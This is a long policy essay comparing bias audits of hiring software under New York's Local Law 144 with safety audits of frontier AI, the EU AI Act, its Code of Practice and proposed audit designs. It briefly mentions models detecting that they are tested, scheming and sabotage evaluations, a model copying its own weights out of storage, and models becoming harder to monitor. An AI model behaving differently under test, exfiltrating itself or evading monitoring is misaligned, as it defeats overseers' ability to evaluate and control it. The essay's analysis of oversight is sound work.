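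Some of the other employers may have been breaking the law, but nobody can tell which ones or how many. The law covers a tool only if its output is the only basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. A missing audit might mean that a company has no such software, that its lawyers think the law does not apply, or that it got a bad result and hid it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up inquiry, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

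Some employers probably hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, score below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues explain that a company might do so because they estimate the fine for not publishing would be at most $547,500 a year, whereas a rejected applicant could use a published low ratio as evidence in a much more expensive lawsuit.

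In a larger, later study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier nine out of 386, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough for the audit to be counted. If each audit contained 20 ratios and 3% of all ratios were low, spread at random, nearly half of the audits would have at least one low ratio.

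Data quality is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 women and 90 of 200 men, for a ratio of 0.89, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 80/250 and the ratio would fall to 0.71. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.16. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits that gave enough information, and found that the true ratio could be below 0.8 in 70% of cases. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

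The rules allow an employer with too few records to use "test data" instead of data from real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. In at least one case the scores came from a random-number generator, so they could not show how the tool treats people. An employer may also use data pooled from other companies that use the same software, and readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit.

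Much of this was legal. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the city's rules largely let the auditor, or a future standards body, decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A good audit standard could therefore have prevented some of the worst practices, such as the random scores.

### Enforcement by complaint

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called DCWP's enforcement of the law "ineffective" after reviewing the two years to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed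 the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting performs such audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits. The agency's review therefore missed employers that had published nothing, where one would expect to find the most biased tools.

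DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. The point about resources is fair, but an agency that waits for complaints will not find much evidence, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them, let alone that the law required an audit of it. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

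Supporters of the law can point to some gains. The law created a market for auditors and the first public data on how commercial hiring tools treat different groups, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. But nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, and Wright and colleagues think its design makes this impossible to find out.

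New York's experience weakens the claim that standards should start with present harms because auditors can measure them. An impact ratio is quick to calculate, but auditors often lacked the data to do it properly, and employers could decide whether to disclose the result.

### Audits that changed something

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic papers on AI audits from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultants and governments. It found that only some of the audits led to consequences, such as a fine, a court order or a change to the product.

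Some audits and investigations have led to action. After journalists examined an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich patients in cities, the authorities abandoned it. The American Civil Liberties Union won a court order that stopped an algorithm from cutting support for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

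Birhane and colleagues conclude that audits have more effect when auditors name a particular system and demand a particular change, and when they can force a response, as regulators can, or work with people who can. Academic auditors often did technically strong work but seldom asked anyone to act on it. *Gender Shades*, which named the companies it tested, was an exception, and the systems improved after it was published.

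These comparisons are rough. Birhane and colleagues picked prominent organisations outside universities, so their examples probably include more successes than a random sample would. They rank journalism as the most effective kind of auditing, but studied only two news organisations closely, both well known for this work. They also note that the effects of academic audits can take years to appear.

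They also found that the timing of an audit, before or after release, mattered less than its aims, its design and how the auditor communicated the results. This doesn't refute supporters of standards for severe risks, who insist on testing before release. Idaho could restore the support it had cut, but a late audit would not help the victims of an engineered pandemic. Early testing is not enough, though, because a company can ignore the result.

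### How a company's safety policy works

For severe risks, the main protection against a developer ignoring a test result is the developer's own safety policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a typical example. Anthropic tests each new model against its capability thresholds, such as the two for chemical and biological weapons. If a model has reached a threshold, or the tests cannot rule that out, the company applies stronger safeguards, such as filters on dangerous biological questions.

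Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In the first half of 2026, companies also restricted models they judged too dangerous to release freely. So these policies affect what companies do, at least when the remedy is a filter or a limited release.

Companies have been less reliable when the remedy would cost more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if they came close to certain red lines. Some of these promises now depend on what competitors do. Anthropic changed its promise in version 3.0 of its policy.

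A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, leaving the world no safer. Amodei's case for legislation starts from a similar worry. But if competition makes the pledge too hard to keep, outsiders should never have relied on it. An auditor who checked one of these companies against its current policy would find no breach, because the company had already rewritten the policy. A New York employer has a similar freedom when it decides that the law doesn't cover its software.

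The thresholds are often vague. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones and asks OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. A company can reasonably answer that the science is not ready, since NIST published its first draft guidance on measuring uplift only in November 2026. A precise number based on a poor test could also be misleading. Until the methods improve, though, two honest auditors could disagree about whether the same results show that a model has crossed a threshold.

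### What a test can miss

A model that shows a tester how to do something dangerous has that ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing only failures (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A criminal who tries 100 times is 99% likely to succeed at least once.

More attempts would help with bad luck but not with poor technique. A model may fail a test, and so look safe, because the tester gave it weak instructions or the wrong software tools, and someone more skilled might succeed with it later. Testers call the effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation". The Future of Life Institute grades companies on it and praises Anthropic for strong elicitation in tests of whether its models can do AI research or scheme against their developers. Brundage and colleagues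 note that red-teaming results depend on the testers' skill.

According to the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, models often detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour outside it. This problem does not arise when an auditor compares the records of applicants whom a hiring tool has already accepted or rejected.

Tests can also exaggerate a danger. The novices in the biology trial gained much less from AI than you would expect from its scores on written virology problems. A flawed test is still better than none, as defenders of ability tests sometimes say, provided the company treats a reassuring result as provisional and does not remove safeguards because of it.

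### Grades from outside

Two recent editions of the *AI Safety Index* offer an outside view of how AI companies behave. The main finding in December 2025 was that companies' practices fell short of their public commitments (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on the US school scale of A to F, using evidence up to 3 June.

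| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | C− |
| xAI | F | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

In the Future of Life Institute's grading, "risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside checks on them, and "safety framework" covers the policies that set thresholds. The institute recommends that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each publish a full framework, so auditors cannot yet check those companies against one. The "current harms" grade combines safety benchmarks with privacy, watermarking, protection against tampering, the company's response to serious incidents, and military use, and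 has little to do with discrimination in hiring.

Companies that do better on current harms do not always do better on future risks. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got better grades than Meta for current harms and worse grades for risk assessment. Nine companies are far too few to establish a pattern, but a customer's impression of Meta would depend on which grade they looked at.

The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several members of its panel share its concerns. The experts also choose how to weight the evidence, and their individual grades are confidential, so nobody else can reproduce the results. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because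 their customers decide how to use the models and can add their own controls. This is a reasonable point about safeguards in finished products, but it is not a reason to skip testing for dangerous abilities before publishing weights, which can't be recalled.

A bigger limitation is that the grades rest mostly on public documents and on a survey that four of the nine companies did not answer. The institute can see that a company has rewritten a pledge, but without access to internal records it usually cannot tell whether the company ran every test it promised or whether managers overruled the staff who ran them.

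### What outside testers can see

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the state of outside assessments of frontier AI in December 2025. Most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. A few, mainly government institutes, had seen more, such as internal documents or the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Evaluators very rarely had access to a model's inner workings.

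Outside evaluators concentrated on what models can do and, increasingly, on what they tend to do, such as deceiving people. They paid much less attention to whether safeguards worked or how companies made decisions. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and companies often updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back. Published accounts sometimes omitted the methods and occasionally the evaluator's name.

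Several of the people who wrote the survey work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research. They stand to gain from a bigger market for audits, but they know better than most what companies let evaluators see.

Brundage and colleagues accept the companies' main argument for keeping some information secret, but they want auditors to read it in confidence, as financial auditors do. They found a few early steps in that direction. METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage, which they count among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four levels of assurance. OpenAI had outsiders review its safety work on a model whose weights it published, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

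Participation is voluntary, and only a few developers take part. Six companies have agreed to hire safety auditors by the end of 2026, which could widen participation, but the deadline does not determine what those auditors will be allowed to read.

### Criteria, money and consequences

Both traditions let the organisation being examined influence the criteria. New York employers decide whether the law covers their software, and frontier developers write their own thresholds. Even honest, independent auditors cannot fully correct for this, because they can only compare a company with the criteria they have.

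Another shared weakness is that auditors can depend on the companies they assess for money or access. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit of its own tools and decided what the auditor would examine. Critics then accused the company of misrepresenting the findings. Birhane and colleagues point out that HireVue announced it would stop analysing applicants' faces only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. In frontier AI, evaluators rely on developers for access and sometimes for money, so they could lose future work if they write a harsh report. Financial auditing has much stricter rules and still has this problem. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients.

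Such conflicts make "audit-washing" easier. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) uses the term for audits that powerful organisations use to look accountable when they are not. This can happen even when the auditor is honest. Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor whose public version of an audit did not disclose how many applicants were in each group. The vendor still presented the audit as ensuring that no bias influenced its screening features, a claim that would have left a reader who trusted it worse off than having no audit.

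A bad audit or test result may not lead to any change. Local Law 144 doesn't require changes to a biased tool, and in mid-2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under it. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a threshold to the decision to release a model. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. By contrast, in the cases of the TikTok fine and the Idaho court order, someone outside the organisation had the power to act.

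### Problems that need different repairs

Most problems specific to bias audits have known solutions. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register, a standard format, and a rule that employers keep old audits available. They also want auditors to check for bias against more groups. New York requires figures only for sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could reject nearly every older or disabled applicant and still have excellent ratios. A city could make all these changes without new research. Missing data is a harder problem because applicants don't have to state their race, but an auditor could report the range of possible ratios instead of a single number.

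Tests for dangerous abilities need better science as well as better rules. Even an independent tester with full access and generous funding would struggle to show that a model cannot do something, or that it will behave the same way in use as it did in the test. The tests can also cause harm, as they did in 2026 with the intrusions into real companies' systems. Testers therefore need secure test environments and close monitoring, which an auditor calculating an impact ratio does not need.

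## How the European Union tried to cover both in one law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the fullest test so far of a single regime. It covers both software that unfairly rejects job applicants and models that might help somebody build a biological weapon. But the rules aimed mostly at present harms have fallen well behind those aimed mostly at severe future risks.

### Two branches

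The act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the rules for AI systems in 2021. The Parliament and the member states' governments added a chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations.

How strictly the act regulates an AI system depends on its use. A company that sells hiring software, for example, has to manage the software's risks, control the quality of its data and make human oversight possible. The act states these duties in general terms, and harmonised standards supply the detail. The European Commission explained the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission requests a standard, and a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC writes it. The Commission then checks the standard against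 the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. A company that follows the standard gets the presumption of conformity only after that citation. The EU has divided work between legislation and standards this way since 1985.

The act sets stricter rules for more capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to do so. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead drafting the code. In a statement published with the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, though they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

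A hiring tool built on a frontier model falls under both branches. The model's developer can follow the Code, while the company that sells the tool must follow the high-risk rules. The division of work between the two branches determines whether anyone checks the model itself for bias.

### Discrimination from draft to draft

CDT Europe was objecting to the first draft of the Code, from November 2024, which put discrimination last. The second draft, in December, sorted the risks into tiers but still included large-scale illegal discrimination.

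In March 2025 the third draft moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration", which also listed privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explains that a developer would consider a risk in the appendix if it was reasonably foreseeable, but would select it for full assessment only if it was specific to "high-impact capabilities". The act uses that term for capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

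Other safeguards depended on which risks the developer selected. For each one, the developer would have to define levels of danger, including one that it would not accept. Outside assessors had to examine only the selected risks. If a developer left out discrimination, nobody would have to check whether that was right.

### The drafters' reasons and the replies

The drafters' main reason was legal. The act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and older and weaker models are biased too, so on a strict reading bias rarely qualifies. The drafters also thought that other laws, and the act's own rules for AI systems, would protect rights better, because harms such as discrimination show up more clearly once somebody has built a model into a product. Finally, they wanted to make compliance easy by using a framework that many companies already had.

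In March 2025 several of the Parliament's negotiators on the act, and the former Spanish minister who had represented the governments, rejected the legal argument in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. They wrote that they had never intended to make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights voluntary. In their view, the drafters had confused the test for which models the duties apply to with the question of which risks a developer must then assess. *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter from the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation and others, took the same view.

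The definition supports both sides. The drafters could cite its requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the lawmakers could cite its inclusion of fundamental rights alongside health, safety and public security. The agreed text also counts for more than negotiators' later accounts of what they meant.

CDT had a reply that holds even if the drafters' reading is correct. Research had found that larger language models can understand African-American English better and yet be more prejudiced against it, so this kind of bias grows with capability. One finding about dialect doesn't show that most AI discrimination works this way, but it is a good reason not to exclude discrimination in advance.

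The argument about other laws had larger gaps. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model usually can't retrain the model, and it must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by giving users information. The third draft required model developers to document how they looked for bias and abuse images in their data, but did not require them to share that documentation with the companies that build products. If a product falls outside the act's high-risk areas, its maker may have no duty under the act to assess its effects on rights.

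CDT also found gaps in the other laws on which the drafters relied:

- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and doesn't require them to assess effects on fundamental rights.
- Data protection law can apply to AI models, but regulators decide case by case whether a given model contains personal data.

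The drafters were right that somebody has to test the finished tool, but the model should be tested too. If ten companies build hiring tools on the same biased model, ten auditors might each have to find a fault that the model's developer could have found once.

5Rights and its co-signatories pointed out that only one of the existing company frameworks the drafters cited set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse content meaningfully. Meta's and Google's frameworks omitted bias. Companies had written these policies mainly for catastrophic risks, so a Code modelled on them would have the same omissions. The signatories suspected that the drafters were under heavy pressure to cut the Code to a minimum so that companies would sign it. The drafters did have a problem, since a voluntary code achieves very little if no company signs it.

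Some organisations in the dispute wanted the Code to cover both discrimination and catastrophes. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which had both signed the 5Rights letter, also sent EU leaders an open letter in 2026 urging full enforcement of the rules for frontier AI (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### What the final Code requires

The Commission published the final Code in July 2025. It specifies four systemic risks:

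- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model makes attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials easier or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps someone strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

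A company that signs the Code must treat all four as systemic risks. For discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights, it must first do an analysis. When it lists possible risks, it must draw on the Code's examples, which include discrimination, privacy, free expression, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. It then considers whether each risk has three "essential characteristics". The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products and services that depend on the model.

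| What the company must do | Four specified risks | Risks to fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the risk | Yes | Yes |
| Treat it as systemic | Yes | Only if its own analysis finds that it is |
| Write scenarios, evaluate the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm | Yes | Only if it treats the risk as systemic |
| Define measurable tiers based on what the model can do | Yes | Only if it treats the risk as systemic, and it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |
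| Hold the model back until the risk is acceptable | Yes | Only if it treats the risk as systemic |

Suppose a developer finds that its model rates job applications lower when the applicant's name suggests a particular ethnic group. The developer must consider discrimination, but if it concludes that much weaker models have the same bias, it can decide that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and go no further under the Code. It could decide this even if its own model were used in far more products and affected far more people.

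The company has to keep a record of the key decisions in its risk assessment, which the Commission's AI Office can ask to see. The AI Office could then challenge a weak reason for leaving out discrimination, if it had the staff to review the record. The experts who led the drafting recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

The final text protects rights better than the third draft because companies must now draw on the listed examples, which had been optional. The entry on manipulation also mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics. But the final text only requires companies to consider risks to rights, while the lawmakers had wanted companies to be required to assess them.

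The Code's rules on reporting serious incidents treat present harms and future risks more equally. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. It has ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

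Unlike California's SB 53 and Colorado's discrimination law, these rules would cover a suicide to which a chatbot contributed. They work less well for discrimination, because the deadline starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and rejected applicants seldom know enough to tell the company.

### Which rules apply now

In June 2026 the Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act and is now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, by 16 months for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and by 12 months for safety components of regulated products (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

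| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
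| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Some rules about present harms therefore do apply. The act bans social scoring, which means judging people by their behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It also bans indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and most uses of AI to infer people's emotions at work or school. Mills (2026) confirms in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the transparency duty took effect on 2 August 2026. But a hiring tool that rejects too many women doesn't necessarily break any of these bans, and telling applicants they are dealing with AI won't make the tool fairer.

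Mills points out that the duties for the eight listed areas have not changed. Raposo, who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, sees this as the problem, because the EU has postponed the rules without fixing them. Supporters of the rules could take some comfort from this, since legislators have delayed the protections but not removed them. In the meantime, applicants can still rely on older laws on discrimination and data protection.

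From 2 December 2027, certain organisations will also have to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they start using it. Uuk reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft assessment form until January.

The rules for general-purpose models are further along. By November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Future Society, Pour Demain and others want the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. They warn that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, which they want the EU to be able to verify.

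### Standards that came late

A company that sells high-risk systems can comply without harmonised standards, but it must then work out for itself what the law's general terms require. The standards have repeatedly been late. According to a presentation from the Council of the EU, the Commission's first request, in 2023, set a deadline of April 2025, and a new request in 2025 moved it to August 2026.

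The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their structure and scope, how they fitted together, and how detailed their technical requirements were. It had also concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the standard for quality management, because it has a fundamentally different concept of risk and a different overall objective. ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the act treats it as the probability and severity of harm. Companies around the world that already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would therefore not get the presumption of conformity from it.

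In October 2025 the standards bodies agreed to work faster. Normally, members comment on a draft during a stage called the enquiry and later hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional, temporary measure that lets the AI standards skip the vote if the enquiry goes well. The committee will then deal with comments in the next version, so a consumer group that spotted a weak requirement might have to wait for a second edition to see it fixed.

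One standard has since completed the whole process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of the first standard in support of the act, which covers quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. On 19 October the Commission announced that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

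EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work. It helps an auditor check whether the company has a procedure for finding bias, but a good procedure doesn't guarantee a fair product. The standards on risk management and trustworthiness deal more directly with the systems themselves. They were still in development when Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's government site on standards, compiled its list. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for enquiry in May 2026.

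Even the new deadline leaves companies little time. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft trustworthiness standard that includes requirements for logging what systems do, is listed for publication on 30 May 2027. If citation then takes about three months, as it did for the quality management standard after adoption, companies will have roughly three months to apply the standard before December 2027.

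### Who writes the standards

Harmonised standards will influence how much protection the high-risk rules give in practice, so it matters who writes them. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman about the joint committee. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the group argued that the public could not find out who the members were, whose interests they represented or what they discussed, and that big technology companies prevailed.

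The European Commission replied that it did not know the experts' affiliations either. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission cited a questionnaire the committee circulated in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence against the charge that industry dominates, but the Commission has no official statistics, and "independents" could include consultants with clients in industry.

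The number of experts is also a poor measure of their influence. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups, while the environmental organisation ECOS mostly follows the work without joining technical discussions. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year on average, but that has to cover its work on standards of every kind. The Commission reasonably argues that technical standards need industry's expertise, but this doesn't justify keeping the names of participating companies secret.

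In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that this interest doesn't extend to drafts and minutes, which have no legal effect, and that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in her letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the court had not ruled on access to documents from the drafting process.

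Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and was working to involve civil society. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised the request two days later.

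Because the Code's drafters published each version, critics could see discrimination move from the compulsory list to an appendix and object before the text was final. If the standards committee weakened a requirement on bias before the enquiry, outsiders would probably not know that a stronger version had existed.

### Why the high-risk rules fell behind

The postponement is poor evidence that concern about catastrophes pushed present harms aside. The standards had already missed their April 2025 deadline, and the people writing them needed consensus on requirements for many kinds of product. The high-risk rules also affect far more companies than the 5 to 15 the Code was written for, so more of them had reason to ask for a delay. Colorado's discrimination law probably ran into trouble for the same reason.

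The Code gives the critics' fear more support. One group of experts wrote a single list of risks, required companies to assess four of them, and left it largely to the companies to decide whether to assess discrimination. But the drafters acknowledged that risks to rights were serious, and the reasons they gave for their choice were the wording of the law, the protection other rules would give, and ease of compliance.

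The two decisions did the most damage in combination. In 2025 the drafters relied partly on the high-risk rules, then due in August 2026, to protect fundamental rights. Legislators postponed those rules a year after the final Code came out. A developer can now decide that bias in its model is not a systemic risk, while a company that builds a hiring tool on the model does not yet have to meet the act's duties on data and risk management. Putting both branches in one law did not prevent this, because nothing required either branch to make up for a delay in the other.

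Separate laws could easily have produced the same gap, since lawmakers drafting a law on frontier models might also have assumed that a discrimination law would arrive on time. The single law did give critics a legal definition that names fundamental rights, which they could cite against the third draft. People who objected when the British institute dropped bias had nothing comparable to cite.

The act also created institutions that deal with both branches. Its Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of two co-chairs in November 2026, and Uuk reports that members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice. The forum can warn the Commission about gaps between the branches, but it cannot bring the December 2027 deadline forward.

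## How a single regime could be built

The EU put its rules for hiring tools and for frontier models in one law, but the law didn't make either set of rules compensate for a delay in the other. A better single regime would have two branches, one for the developers of the most capable models and one for particular uses of AI, such as hiring. The branches would share whatever works the same way for both, but use different tests and limits, and they would pass their findings to each other.

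Brundage and colleagues provide the fullest recent design for the developers' branch. Parts of it would also work for the other branch, but that branch would need much that the design doesn't include.

### Which risks and which companies

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors cover four kinds of risk at frontier developers:

- deliberate misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud, and sexual images of children or of people who have not consented;
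- unintended behaviour, from an AI agent that permanently deletes important files to a loss of human control;
- failures of information security, such as the theft of customers' data or of a model's weights;
- harm that arises from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence and self-harm.

All four include present harms. Brundage and colleagues compared the list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. They found that it covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car accidents, and those that did not cause very significant harm. This is weaker evidence of the list's coverage than it sounds, because the database can include only incidents that somebody noticed, and rejected job applicants rarely notice when an AI system has treated them unfairly.

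Discrimination appears only in the glossary, which classes biased outputs as unintended behaviour if they are serious enough to risk large-scale harm. CDT Europe objected to the same "large-scale" condition in the EU's draft code because it could exclude harm to small minorities. A single regime should list discrimination as a risk and drop the "large-scale" condition.

The design also leaves out gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. Somebody else would therefore need to monitor much of the slow path to catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes.

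A bigger limit is that the design covers only companies that train frontier models or significantly extend what they can do. It leaves out companies that only deploy other people's models, including most employers and many sellers of hiring software. It also defines "frontier" as no more than a year behind the best systems. A model could drop out of the developers' branch while thousands of employers still used tools built on it, so a single regime should keep a model in scope as long as it is widely used.

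Brundage and colleagues want assessments of how AI behaves in particular high-risk settings, because they don't think audits of developers are enough. They also think an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. Adding a branch for particular uses would therefore complete their design.

### What the branches can share

Both branches can begin with a review of the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which auditors are right about what they examined but wrong about the company. For example, a developer's public chatbot may be well controlled while its staff use an internal version with fewer restrictions and wider access. A hiring tool may treat a bank's applicants fairly, while a version adjusted for a retailer does not. In either branch, the auditor needs a complete list of the company's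 systems and must know who can stop a release.

Both branches can use largely the same rules on independence. Lead auditors should own no shares in a company they audit, and should observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and working for the companies. Their firm should not depend too heavily on one client. Other professions often become concerned when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, but that limit may be unworkable here because there are so few frontier developers. A firm with five equal clients gets 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues note that a firm with other kinds of client would find the limit easier to meet, so letting firms qualify for both branches would help a little.

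Auditors in both branches need private information, and similar methods can protect it. Auditors can work at the company's offices, use monitored computers that the company supplies, or examine data in a "clean room", an isolated environment that prevents them from taking copies. If a company unjustifiably refuses access, auditors should count the refusal against it. Under that rule, an employer that withheld applicants' records without a good reason could not get a favourable audit.

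One office could receive incident reports for both branches, then decide which auditors need to see them. This matters most for harms that nobody has classified yet, as was once true of chatbots' part in self-harm. Both branches could also publish findings in the same format, covering the scope of the audit, anything the auditor left out and why, the conclusions, and how much confidence they deserve.

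### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to express that confidence. The level describes the audit, not the company's safety, so a very thorough audit could conclude with high confidence that the company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
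| 2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's internal workings, plus logs and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years; full access to models, records and staff | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
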